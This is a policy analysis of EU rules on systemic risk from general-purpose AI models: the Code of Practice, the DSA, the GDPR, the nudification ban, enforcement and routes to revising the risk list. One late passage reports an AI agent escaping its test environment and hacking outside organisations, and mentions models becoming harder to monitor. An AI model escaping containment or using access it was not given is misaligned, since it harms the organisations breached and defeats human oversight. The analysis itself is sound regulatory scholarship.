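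Dependence on a few models is a separate danger. Hacker and colleagues describe how institutions that use models trained on similar data could react the same way under stress. If banks' models all recommend selling the same assets at once, prices fall further and trigger more sales. An economy could also suffer if a foreign provider sharply raised its prices or withdrew a model that essential businesses relied on.

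Power can concentrate through the same dependence. A company with the best model earns more, buys more computing power and uses its model to build a better one, so its rivals fall further behind. Governments that rely on the company may hesitate to regulate it. Governments can also gain power themselves. Leaders have always needed officials, soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. If AI did their work, leaders would be less constrained.

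There is a good case that these harms meet the specificity condition. A model that can do a whole job can replace more workers than one that can only draft letters, and only frontier models give an advantage over rivals. The harms would also spread through products, since most businesses get AI through software built on another company's model. The size of the harms is much harder to establish. Uuk and colleagues collected descriptions of these risks but didn't estimate how likely or severe they are.

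Providers have no accepted evaluation for measuring how much a particular model adds to either risk. The closest tests measure a model's ability. Vanschoren describes one by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would take, then finds the length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. A result of eight hours would suggest that the model can do a day's work on some tasks, but it wouldn't show whether employers will dismiss staff, give them more work or cut the prices they charge customers.

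Those outcomes depend on wages, labour law, competition and what other companies release. Two identical models could have very different effects if one had ten rivals and the other had a monopoly. A laboratory test can't show the difference because it covers only the model.

A provider could still collect evidence, such as which occupational tasks its model can complete, how many businesses depend on it and how quickly they could switch to another. The AI Office could combine this evidence across companies, which no single provider can do. It would need to examine concentration of power especially closely, because the harm may result directly from a provider's commercial success. A provider may well hope that every bank in Europe comes to depend on its model, whereas it would not want the model used in a biological attack.

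## Do other EU laws already cover the harms left off the list?

When the chairs took discrimination off the compulsory list in March 2025, they wrote that other rules could deal "better" with the harms they had left out. They pointed to the AI Act's chapters on AI systems, the DSA, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which restrains the largest digital companies. CDT, which quotes the passage, went through these one by one and concluded that they leave large gaps. Parts of that analysis are out of date because the EU has since banned "nudification" apps and postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

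Article 55 places duties on a model's developer before release, so another law is a full substitute only if it does the same. Suppose a developer sells access to a frontier model, and other companies use it to build a hiring tool, a companion chatbot and an image editor. A law could instead place duties on those companies, on the social networks where the output spreads, or on the people who misuse it.

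### The Digital Services Act

Article 34 of the DSA makes very large online platforms and search engines assess four groups of systemic risk, which Hacker and colleagues set out:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination;
- negative effects on public debate, elections and public security;
- negative effects related to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to physical or mental well-being.

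These groups include most of the social harms that the Code leaves to providers, and a platform has fewer ways to exclude them. The DSA has no specificity condition, so a social network with many fake nudes must assess them even if decade-old software made them all. It also has no market condition, although the EU based both the DSA and the AI Act on the same treaty article about the internal market.

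The duty applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess their risks every year and before they add a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. X arguably had to do such an assessment before it let users edit other people's photos with Grok, but it never mentioned the chatbot in its annual risk reports.

In the example, the DSA imposes duties on the social network where the fake images spread. CDT points out that a developer has these duties only if it also runs a very large platform or search engine and uses its model there. Hacker and colleagues report that the Commission has been considering whether to designate ChatGPT's search function under the DSA. Telegram also doesn't fit neatly into the DSA's definition of a platform, although Jóźwiak and Ohnesorge describe how abusers use it to coordinate attacks on women across several networks.

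Platforms have also done the assessments badly. Jóźwiak and Ohnesorge cite an analysis of large pornography sites' reports, which found that the reports discussed gender-based violence only in general terms and proposed equally general remedies. The Commission's investigations of those sites concern the protection of minors, and its only case on gender-based violence is the one about X and Grok. The Commission has promised guidelines on gender-based violence as part of its gender equality strategy for 2026 to 2030. It has also drafted new guidance on generative AI and elections. Its *Targeted consultation on the draft revised election guidelines* addresses that guidance to very large platforms and search engines.

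Even a diligent platform can do little about the model itself. The European Board for Digital Services, where the national regulators meet, has listed examples of measures against gender-based violence, including training moderators, matching uploads against known abusive images and making extreme misogyny less visible. A platform takes all of these steps after someone has made the image.

The DSA also gives victims some remedies. Anyone can report illegal content to a hosting service, which must deal with the report promptly. Reports from specialist groups, such as the German organisation HateAid, get priority. These procedures help to remove a picture but can't retrieve copies that other people have made.

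### When the model is inside the platform

Recital 118 of the AI Act is the best legal support for relying on the DSA. It concerns models built into very large platforms and search engines, whose providers already manage risks under the DSA. Their corresponding duties under the AI Act "should be presumed to be fulfilled" unless significant systemic risks that the DSA doesn't cover emerge and are identified in those models.

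This presumption helps a company that puts its own model into its own search engine, but it doesn't obviously extend to the same model when other companies use it elsewhere. It also depends on the quality of the platform's assessment, and the Grok case shows that such an assessment can contain very little. Hacker and colleagues accept the presumption only if the platform examines the model and its surroundings together. For Bing, Microsoft would have to study both how often the chatbot is wrong and how placing its answers at the top of a search page changes what people read and believe.

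The Digital Omnibus on AI changed who supervises these combinations. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Office alone enforces the AI Act's rules for AI systems that are part of a very large platform or search engine and, with some exceptions, for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can inspect offices, demand access to a system and impose penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day that a company refuses to comply.

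Having one supervisor should reduce contradictory decisions, but the Omnibus also makes the DSA assessment the "first point of entry" for AI built into platforms. The Commission's DSA staff may consult the AI Office, which can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. Under a recital, officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If X gave the Commission damaging test results about Grok in the DSA case, the AI Office might need X's permission to use them.

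### The rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act's high-risk rules best fit the hiring tool in the example. The tool's maker will have to manage risks to fundamental rights and check the data for biases that could lead to discrimination. These duties will apply without anyone having to show that the most advanced models are worse than older ones.

CDT mainly objects that these duties bind the maker of the tool. The maker has to deal only with risks that it can reasonably reduce through the tool's design and development, or by providing technical information. CDT concludes that the rule doesn't cover a bias in the underlying model, because redesigning the tool is unlikely to change the model. That conclusion goes too far, because the maker can hide applicants' names from the model, compare its recommendations for men and women, or choose another model. But the maker can't retrain a frontier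 model, and many companies may each have to work around a defect that the model's developer could have fixed once.

Most products built on general-purpose models will also fall outside the high-risk category. For example, an ordinary chatbot can give women worse career advice than men without being a recruitment system, which the Act treats as high-risk. The Act separately requires an assessment of effects on fundamental rights, but CDT notes that this applies only to public authorities and certain private users of high-risk systems.

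The Omnibus delayed even this protection, to December 2027 for hiring, credit and similar uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU said that technical standards were late and national authorities were unprepared. A system on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could launch a biased hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it under the old rules for years, as long as it didn't change the design significantly.

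The developer of the underlying model will have one relevant duty under Article 25, as amended. It must agree in writing to give the maker of a high-risk system the information, technical access and help the maker needs to comply. Breaking this rule can lead to a fine, and developers of open-source general-purpose models are not exempt. The duty partly answers CDT's complaint that companies building on a model would receive too little information about it, though a developer that has never tested for bias will have few results to share.

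The Omnibus also made such tests easier by letting developers of any AI model use sensitive data, such as people's ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct harmful bias. The same provision "does not create any obligation" to look for such bias.

### Data protection and competition law

The chairs had a point about privacy, because the GDPR binds developers before release. A company that trains a model on personal data must have a legal basis for using the data and must use no more than it needs. If the processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, the company must also assess the effects before the processing begins.

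CDT responds that nobody has settled how these duties apply to AI models. In 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, gave an opinion on when a trained model still contains personal data. Authorities have to decide this case by case, and if a model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model itself. The Board suggested measures that could make a model anonymous but didn't require any. CDT wanted the Code to turn those suggestions into common practice.

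The GDPR also protects only people whose data someone processes. It can help a man when a chatbot generates a false claim that he committed a crime, or a woman when someone uses an app to turn her photo into a fake nude, but it offers little protection against a model that repeats stereotypes about women in general.

In the recent *Russmedia* case, an advertisement on an online marketplace falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her real photos and phone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the marketplace must identify advertisements containing sensitive personal data before publishing them and check that the advertiser may use the data. Jóźwiak and Ohnesorge agree with the Court that prevention is necessary, but think it chose the wrong law, because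 websites will have to monitor their users more closely. The ruling concerned a website that publishes advertisements, so it doesn't establish a duty to test an AI model for abuse.

The DMA does the least to address these harms. It applies to companies the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers" and regulates their core services, such as search engines and app stores. CDT found no requirement in it to assess risks to fundamental rights. The DMA could limit some concentration of power, for example by stopping a gatekeeper from favouring its own chatbot in its search results, but a developer can become very powerful without being a gatekeeper.

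### Criminal law on violence against women

Directive 2024/1385 requires every member state to make certain forms of violence against women crimes. Four of them happen online:

- sharing intimate or manipulated material without consent;
- cyberstalking;
- cyber harassment;
- inciting violence or hatred.

Member states have until 14 June 2027 to pass the national laws that put the directive into effect. Some countries already punish these acts, but until then a victim's protection may depend on which country she lives in.

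The directive covers stalking and harassment, which the Code's four listed risks almost entirely leave out. According to Jóźwiak and Ohnesorge, the directive's offence for manipulated images requires material that shows a person engaged in sexual activities, so a fake picture of a woman standing naked may not qualify.

These crimes apply to the person who shares the image or stalks the victim. They don't require the developer of a model used in the crime to test it beforehand. The directive may still help victims indirectly, because a clear criminal offence makes it easier for them to show a platform that the content is illegal.

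### The ban on nudification apps

The Omnibus made the most important change since CDT's analysis by adding a ban to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists forbidden practices. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. A second provision covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

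A company may not put such a system on the market if the system's purpose is to make this material. It also may not do so if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can obtain without significant technical changes, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A company can therefore break the law with an ordinary image editor even if it never wanted anyone to use the editor to create fake nudes.

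The Omnibus suggests safeguards for different stages. A developer can remove abusive material from the training data and train the model to refuse requests for it. A company running a product can filter prompts and pictures, detect repeated misuse and act on victims' reports. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the abuse or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, including when users try to get round them in foreseeable ways. The law doesn't set a maximum failure rate.

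#### Does it bind the model's developer?

The ban refers only to AI systems. Companies such as OpenAI and xAI have to comply for their own chatbots. A developer that sells only access to a model could argue that it hasn't put a system on the market, so the duty would fall on the company that used the model to build an image editor. That company might depend on the developer for some safeguards, such as refusal training, but Article 25 guarantees it technical help only if its system is high-risk. Otherwise, it would have to negotiate for help, add its own filters or choose another model.

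Many developers will probably put some protection into their models anyway, because their own products need it. But they could comply by adding a filter to their own app, which would not protect other companies' products.

The AI Act usually exempts open-source AI systems, but Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this exemption doesn't cover systems that fall under Article 5. When someone finds a way around the safeguards, the provider's response may depend on how it released the system, since nobody can add a filter to copies that people have already downloaded.

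#### What it leaves out

Much of what Grok produced would have fallen outside the ban. It does not cover realistic pictures of partly undressed people that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity, so most pictures of women in bikinis or underwear would be lawful under this provision, however humiliating they are for the women shown. Jóźwiak and Ohnesorge add that people and cultures differ in what they consider intimate.

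The ban on use may also not cover many abusers, because the AI Act's duties for users don't apply to individuals acting for purely personal, non-professional purposes. That exemption could cover a man who makes a fake nude of a colleague at home. National criminal law may still apply to him, especially if he shares the image.

Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). This maximum is more than twice as high as under Article 55.

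Enforcement has barely begun. Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU when the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Such an early count is weak evidence of whether the ban will work, but some countries aren't ready to enforce it. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper enforcement framework, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The AI Office supervises Grok, but national authorities have to pursue most small apps that run on another company's model.

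Providers also don't know exactly which safeguards are enough. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, notes that the Commission's 2025 guidelines on forbidden practices don't cover the new ban. The Commission has drafted new guidelines and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

### Would a specific law protect victims better?

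The ban makes the chairs' argument stronger than it was in March 2025. It covers small image generators, which would stay outside Article 55 even if the Code listed gender-based violence. It also requires safeguards whether or not the provider considers the risk systemic.

Extra assessments also cost money. Hacker and colleagues mention scholars who fear that duplicate or conflicting risk assessments could hold back innovation. A company with its own model and search engine might have to examine discrimination under the DSA, the GDPR, the high-risk rules and Article 55, each with its own definitions and paperwork. Writing a fourth report would leave its staff less time to improve a filter. The EU accepted part of this argument in the Omnibus, which states that complying with the AI Act has been more burdensome than expected.

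But legislators can ban only what they have recognised and can define. The nudification ban took effect eleven months after Grok flooded X with sexualised pictures, and people had been making fake nudes for years before that. If AI companies have a duty to look for risks, they can catch a harm before it causes a scandal or there is a law against it.

Under the Omnibus, the Commission may limit AI Act duties for AI in certain regulated products only where the overlapping law gives at least equal protection. The EU didn't write this test for Article 55, but it is a fair way to judge the claim that other laws deal better with the unlisted harms. The ban on fake nudes comes close to passing because it requires safeguards before release, although it may not cover a company that supplies only a model. Other laws fall short on discrimination by a general chatbot, because none of them requires the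 developer to test for it.

Companies can also reduce duplicate work without skipping the assessment. Under the Omnibus, an organisation that has already done a data protection assessment can refer to it in its fundamental-rights assessment instead of repeating the work. A developer could likewise use the same bias tests for its Model Report and for the companies that build hiring tools on its model.

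Among forms of gender-based violence, the ban is strongest on fake nudes, which have the weakest case for being listed in the Code. The case is stronger for automated stalking and long harassment campaigns, but the ban doesn't cover them, and the directive applies only to the abuser. The ban is therefore a poor reason to leave those harms out of a developer's tests.

### The remaining gaps

Some smaller rules in the AI Act are also relevant. Since August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are talking to an AI and deepfakes have had to carry labels, according to the European Commission. A label may stop a fake video from deceiving voters, but it does little to protect a woman shown in a fake nude. Developers must also record their models' known or estimated energy consumption in the technical documentation required by Article 53.

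The table's last column covers a developer that supplies only the model, and leaves out Article 55 and the Code. "Platforms" means very large online platforms and search engines.

| Harm | DSA | AI Act rules for systems | GDPR | Directive on violence against women | What the developer must do before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake images of intimate parts or sexual activity | Platforms assess it | Ban, unless safeguards are adequate | Covers use of the victim's data | Sharing is a crime, with gaps | Probably nothing specific |
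| Fake images in underwear or swimwear | Platforms assess it | Labels | Covers use of the victim's data | Only if it amounts to another offence, such as harassment | Nothing specific |
| Stalking and harassment | Platforms assess it | No general duty | Covers use of the victim's data | Crimes | Nothing specific |
| Biased hiring or lending | Only through a platform | High-risk duties from December 2027 | Partial cover | None | Agree to help the tool's maker, from December 2027 |
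| Bias in a general chatbot | Only through a platform | No general duty | Little cover | None | Nothing specific |
| Loss of privacy | Platforms assess it | Some high-risk duties | Main source of protection | Only if it amounts to an offence | Follow the GDPR when training on personal data |
| False information | Platforms assess many forms | Labels on deepfakes | Covers claims about identifiable people | None | Nothing specific |
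| Emotional reliance on chatbots | Only through a platform | Chatbots disclose that they are AI | Little cover | None | Nothing specific |
| Environmental damage | Some scholars think it counts | No general duty | None | None | Record energy consumption |
| Concentrated power | Not listed | No general duty | None | None | Nothing specific, though the DMA restrains gatekeepers |

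## Who decides in practice whether an unlisted harm counts, and how could the list change?

A developer has to test its model for a harm only if the harm counts as a systemic risk under Article 55 or another law requires the test. Most of the leading American and European developers have signed the Code, so they use its procedure to decide whether a harm counts.

### Who signed and who didn't

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Kroet (2025) reported 26 on 1 August 2025, and the Commission's list does not explain the difference. Many of the 21 are small or specialised companies, and the Safety and Security chapter affects them only if they have a model in the upper tier.

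xAI signed that chapter alone. It said that it "supports AI safety", according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, but it considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful, as Outlook Business (2025) reported.

Meta did not sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, complained of "legal uncertainties" for developers and measures that went beyond the Act, according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta hasn't committed to working through the examples in Appendix 1.1, so it would have to defend its own method for any model it has in the upper tier. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI aren't on the list of signatories either, though that doesn't show that they refused to sign.

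The signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to help them apply the Code consistently. It would be a good place to agree on how to compare old and new models, for example, but rewriting the Code is not part of its job.

### Who makes the decision inside a company

The Code doesn't name the person who decides that a harm isn't systemic. Measure 8.1 instead divides the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities. In the Future of Life Institute's edition, a company is presumed to have divided them properly if it does the following:

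- a board committee, or another independent body, oversees the process;
- the executives who run research or products "own" the risks and manage them;
- an executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the process, including the risk assessments;
- an internal auditor or similar person tells the board whether the process is adequate.

Companies can choose another arrangement, and small ones can use a simpler version. The European Commission's study of how to interpret these rules, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), identifies Measure 8.1 as the part of Commitment 8 that most needs clarification.

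The arrangement puts some distance between the people who assess a risk and the people who want to release the model. But the executive who owns a risk may also have a launch date to meet, and the Code gives the risk officer no veto. Measure 8.1 does not determine whose view prevails if the two disagree, for instance about whether emotional reliance on chatbots is a systemic risk. The company must describe its division of responsibilities in its Framework, so the AI Office can find out whom to ask about such a decision.

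### What companies have published

Signatories must publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information, and they don't have to publish a summary of a Model Report if the model is no riskier than a safe comparison model. A summary must describe the risk assessment results in general terms, but it doesn't have to list the harms the signatory considered and rejected.

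Many developers also publish their own safety frameworks, most of which they first wrote before the Code existed. The table covers the 2025 editions from six signatories of the chapter. Companies revise these documents often, so the table shows the companies' positions around the time they signed.

| Company and document | Weapons | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Manipulation | Discrimination or sexual abuse |
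|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April) | Biological and chemical | Yes | AI that improves itself | Removed | No |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (May) | Yes | Under study, without a threshold | Automated AI research | No | No |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September) | Yes | Yes | Automated AI research and misaligned models | Yes | No |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (February) | Yes | Yes | Advanced autonomy | No | No |
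| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework (February) | Yes | Yes | Automated AI research | No | No |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No separate category | No |

Of the six public frameworks, only Google's set a threshold for manipulation, and none set one for any other social harm. But every signatory with a model in the upper tier must assess manipulation, so the other five companies have to cover it somewhere else. The public frameworks therefore don't reliably show what a company has told the AI Office. A company could have classified discrimination as a systemic risk in its confidential Model Report, or decided there that it wasn't one, and its public framework would look the same.

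OpenAI has published a general framework. Just before enforcement began, it also explained how its safety, security and transparency work matches the Code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026).

### What the AI Office sees, and when

The AI Office doesn't approve models before release, but a signatory must give it the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The report must explain the company's assumptions about how people will use the model and which products will contain it. An official could check these assumptions against the evidence. For example, if a company dismissed intimate images because it expected few people to edit photos of strangers, the Grok episode would be a good reason to ask for more justification.

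A signatory can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it submits an interim version on time and the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith. The interim report must justify accepting the risks the signatory has identified, but it doesn't have to describe how the signatory searched for unlisted ones. A model could therefore be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office learns anything about that search.

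The company must also update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed. Each update is based on a new full assessment, so a decision to reject a harm should come up again about twice a year for these models.

The provider first decides whether an unlisted harm counts as a systemic risk. If the AI Office disagrees with a rejection, it can demand documents under Article 91, evaluate the model under Article 92, order corrective measures under Article 93 and impose fines under Article 101 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The provider could challenge a fine before the Court of Justice by arguing that the harm fails the specificity condition. The Court has the final say on what Article 3(65) means.

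### Can outside evaluators question the choice of risks?

Appendix 3.5 gives outside evaluators no role in choosing the risks, and requires them to have expertise in the risk they are testing for. A company that has identified only the four specified risks would hire specialists in weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and would have no reason to hire a specialist in domestic abuse.

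The appendix does not prohibit an evaluator from adding that the signatory has overlooked something. The signatory must include any available evaluator reports in its Model Report, as far as confidentiality allows, so the comment could reach the AI Office.

Evaluators who get access after release have more freedom to publish, because a signatory normally can't delay or block their findings for more than 30 business days. But the signatory sets the criteria for selecting them and grants access in relation to risks it has already identified. The AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators, the subject of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Better qualified evaluators would improve companies' tests but wouldn't widen the range of harms they cover.

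Researchers who have no arrangement with the company are probably the more useful outsiders for unlisted harms. Three organisations, for example, used public posts to count Grok's images. Signatories must search for such research when they list possible risks.

### Serious incidents

Incident reports can bring a rejected harm back to the AI Office's attention, because a serious incident under Article 3(49) doesn't have to come from a systemic risk. Measure 9.3 of the Code sets the deadlines, which run from the day the signatory learns of its model's involvement:

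| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |
| Breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Suppose a recruitment tool built on a frontier model rejects women because of their sex, which EU equality law forbids. If the developer learns on 1 March that its model was involved, its first report is due by 16 March. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The final report must analyse the root cause, including the model outputs that led to the harm. The developer need only reasonably suspect that its model caused the breach for the duty to apply, and under recital 10 of the chapter,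 a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

The duty works less well for discrimination than for deaths or data breaches, which people usually notice. A woman who doesn't get an interview rarely learns that software marked her down. Signatories have to look for incidents in police and media reports, research and social media, but discrimination may not appear in any of these. If it causes none of the other harms in the table, discrimination counts as a serious incident only if it breaches EU law protecting fundamental rights. A chatbot that gives women slightly worse career advice may not breach that law, even if it gives such advice millions of times.

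Fake nudes may now be easier to bring under the duty to report. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned companies from offering an image editor without adequate safeguards against fake nudes, and the ban arguably exists to protect fundamental rights. If the editor runs on another company's frontier model, the model's developer may have to report the breach once it learns of it.

A signatory must reconsider its assessment if a reported incident undermines it, but the report doesn't make the harm systemic. Reports also let the AI Office compare incidents across companies. Ten similar reports from different providers would show that a harm is widespread, but not that the newest models make it markedly worse, unless the reports also covered older models.

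### The scientific panel and complaints

The panel of independent scientific experts can alert the Commission under Article 90 if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The article doesn't use the term "systemic risk" for this ground, so the panel could raise an alert about gender-based violence without first deciding whether it meets the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). The Commission can then evaluate the model, but it could demand safeguards based on that evaluation only for a systemic risk.

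The scientific panel's experts took up their posts in June 2026. On 23 November they discussed their first areas of work, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Three of these were weapons, cyber risk and loss of control. A fourth combined harmful manipulation with "socio-technical risks", a broad term that could include discrimination, harassment or emotional reliance on chatbots. The Commission hasn't said which harms the panel will study under that heading.

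Anyone can use the AI Office's new complaint tool to report a suspected breach of the rules the office enforces. Companies that build on a model can complain about its developer through a separate channel, and whistleblowers have a protected channel of their own. A women's shelter could complain that a provider had wrongly decided automated stalking wasn't a systemic risk, but it wouldn't have seen the Model Report, so it would have to argue from the model's public behaviour. A whistleblower at the provider could supply the report.

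### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The Commission used its powers for the first time in late August. Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the requests covered three subjects: protecting models from theft, the access developers give outside evaluators, and monitoring after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with the copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Not every provider received a request, because the AI Office had already been in close contact with some of them.

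The next requests followed two incidents in the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both developers handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews reporting summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Some lawyers argue that such incidents fall under the Act's exemption for research.

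The scientific panel contributed questions to these requests. The Commission asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

All the steps reported so far are requests for information, and none of the publicly described questions is about how a company decided that discrimination or sexual abuse wasn't systemic. The additional Article 55 questions in August may have covered this. The AI Office understandably began with agents that had just broken into other organisations' computers, but this order of work favours the listed risks, as Hacker and colleagues expected.

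Low staffing makes this more likely to continue. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before enforcement began. The chairs of the safety chapter had supported a call for 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 for implementing the Act as a whole.

In November, the think tank The Future Society complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Two other organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined the letter. They want the EU to be able to verify providers' claims, such as those about computing power and test results. If a provider has decided that a harm is not a systemic risk, there may be no test results to verify. The AI Office would then have to run its own tests or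 require the provider to show how it reached its conclusion.

### Six ways to change what counts

The Code's list is one of several places where the EU could settle the status of an unlisted harm.

| Route | Legal basis | Who controls it | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information to signatories | Measure 2.1 of the Code | AI Office, scientific panel and bodies the AI Office endorses | Signatories must take it into account when they list possible risks |
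| Guidelines | Article 96 of the Act | Commission | Explain when a harm meets the definition, for all providers |
| New version of the Code | Article 56 | The drafters write it, and the Commission assesses it after hearing the AI Board | Add a specified risk or a new example |
| Harmonised standard | Article 40 | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Add the harm to a method that brings a presumption of compliance |
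| Common rules | Article 56(9) | Commission, with a committee of member states | Set binding rules for all providers |
| Amendment of Article 3(65) | Ordinary legislative procedure | Commission proposes, Parliament and Council decide | Change the definition itself |

#### Information and guidelines

Sending information is the quickest route because it needs no consultation or vote. The AI Office can write to a single signatory or publish a warning for all of them. It can also endorse another organisation's work for this purpose, and the Code's example is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. To follow Measure 2.1, a signatory must consider the information, but it can still reject the harm.

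Guidelines could do more, because they can explain the definition itself. They could specify which older model to compare a new one with, whether to measure the risk before safeguards, how large an increase in risk has to be, and whether reach counts. These answers would affect every unlisted harm. Signatories have already agreed to interpret the chapter in line with the AI Office's guidance, and the guidelines would also show non-signatories how the Commission reads the Act.

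The Commission can issue guidelines without the companies' consent, but it can't use them to override Article 3(65), and the Court could reject its interpretation of the article. Guidelines could also narrow the category of systemic risks. The chairs wanted the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to frontier models. Such a statement could make it easier for providers to dismiss social harms.

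#### Revising the Code

Only a new version of the Code could turn an unlisted harm into a specified systemic risk. Article 56 tasks the AI Office with, among other things, encouraging and facilitating reviews of codes of practice, but sets no date for one. In July 2025 the chairs asked the Commission to introduce a regular review, for example every two years, with input from independent experts and other interested groups. They thought it could be lighter than the original nine months of drafting, and wanted emergency updates to be possible in very rare cases.

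If the Code is reviewed every two years, the first review would be in mid-2027. As of September 2026, the Commission's page on the Code did not mention a review.

The Code is voluntary, which limits how far a revision can go. A signatory that objects to a longer list could withdraw, and presumably none could be held to a new version without agreeing to it. The Commission would therefore have to weigh a longer list against the number of companies willing to follow it. Companies have less leverage than in 2025, though, because a provider that leaves the Code would have to justify its own method to a regulator that can now fine it.

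#### Standards and common rules

A harmonised standard could eventually replace the Code as the main way to show compliance. It could keep the four listed risks, add to them or have no list at all. Companies would find it attractive because following it would give them a presumption of compliance. It would probably take a long time to arrive, since the standards for high-risk systems were so late that the EU postponed the rules that depended on them.

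Common rules would be the strongest option short of new legislation, because they would bind every provider, including Meta. But Article 56 allows them only if a code wasn't finished by 2 August 2025 or is found inadequate. The Code was published in time, and the Commission and the AI Board confirmed that it was adequate. To impose common rules, the Commission would first have to conclude that the Code is no longer adequate, and a provider could dispute whether Article 56 allows the Commission to reverse its assessment.

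#### Changing the law

The Commission can adjust the compute threshold and the designation criteria in Annex XIII by itself, but Parliament and the member states would have to agree to any change in the definition of systemic risk. They could remove the specificity condition, as Hacker and colleagues propose, or write a list of harms into the Act, as they did in the DSA.

EU legislators can act fairly quickly if they want to. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, and it became law in July 2026. During those eight months the legislators added the ban on nudification apps, which the Commission now lists as the ninth prohibited practice, but they did not change the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65).

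### Could gender-based violence be added without new legislation?

In principle, the first five routes could deal with gender-based violence without new legislation, though common rules aren't available while the Code counts as adequate. All five have to stay within the present definition. On the level reading, that definition could cover automated stalking and long harassment campaigns, but probably not fake nude photos, which the EU has dealt with through a ban instead.

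The AI Office could begin by giving signatories information under Measure 2.1, asking them to consider stalking, impersonation and harassment as well as intimate images. It could then use Article 91 to request any comparisons they hold of old and new models. If these showed a marked increase, the Commission would have grounds for guidelines or for a new entry in Appendix 1.4. If a company had never made the comparison, the AI Office could run one itself or ask the scientific panel for help.

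Campaigners for a longer list have also gained a formal position. According to Uuk, the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies, civil society and other groups, elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera as one of its two co-chairs on 16 November. She is deputy director of CDT Europe, part of the organisation that objected when discrimination came off the list. The Forum is considering AI companions as one of its first subjects. It can advise the Commission but has no power over the Code.
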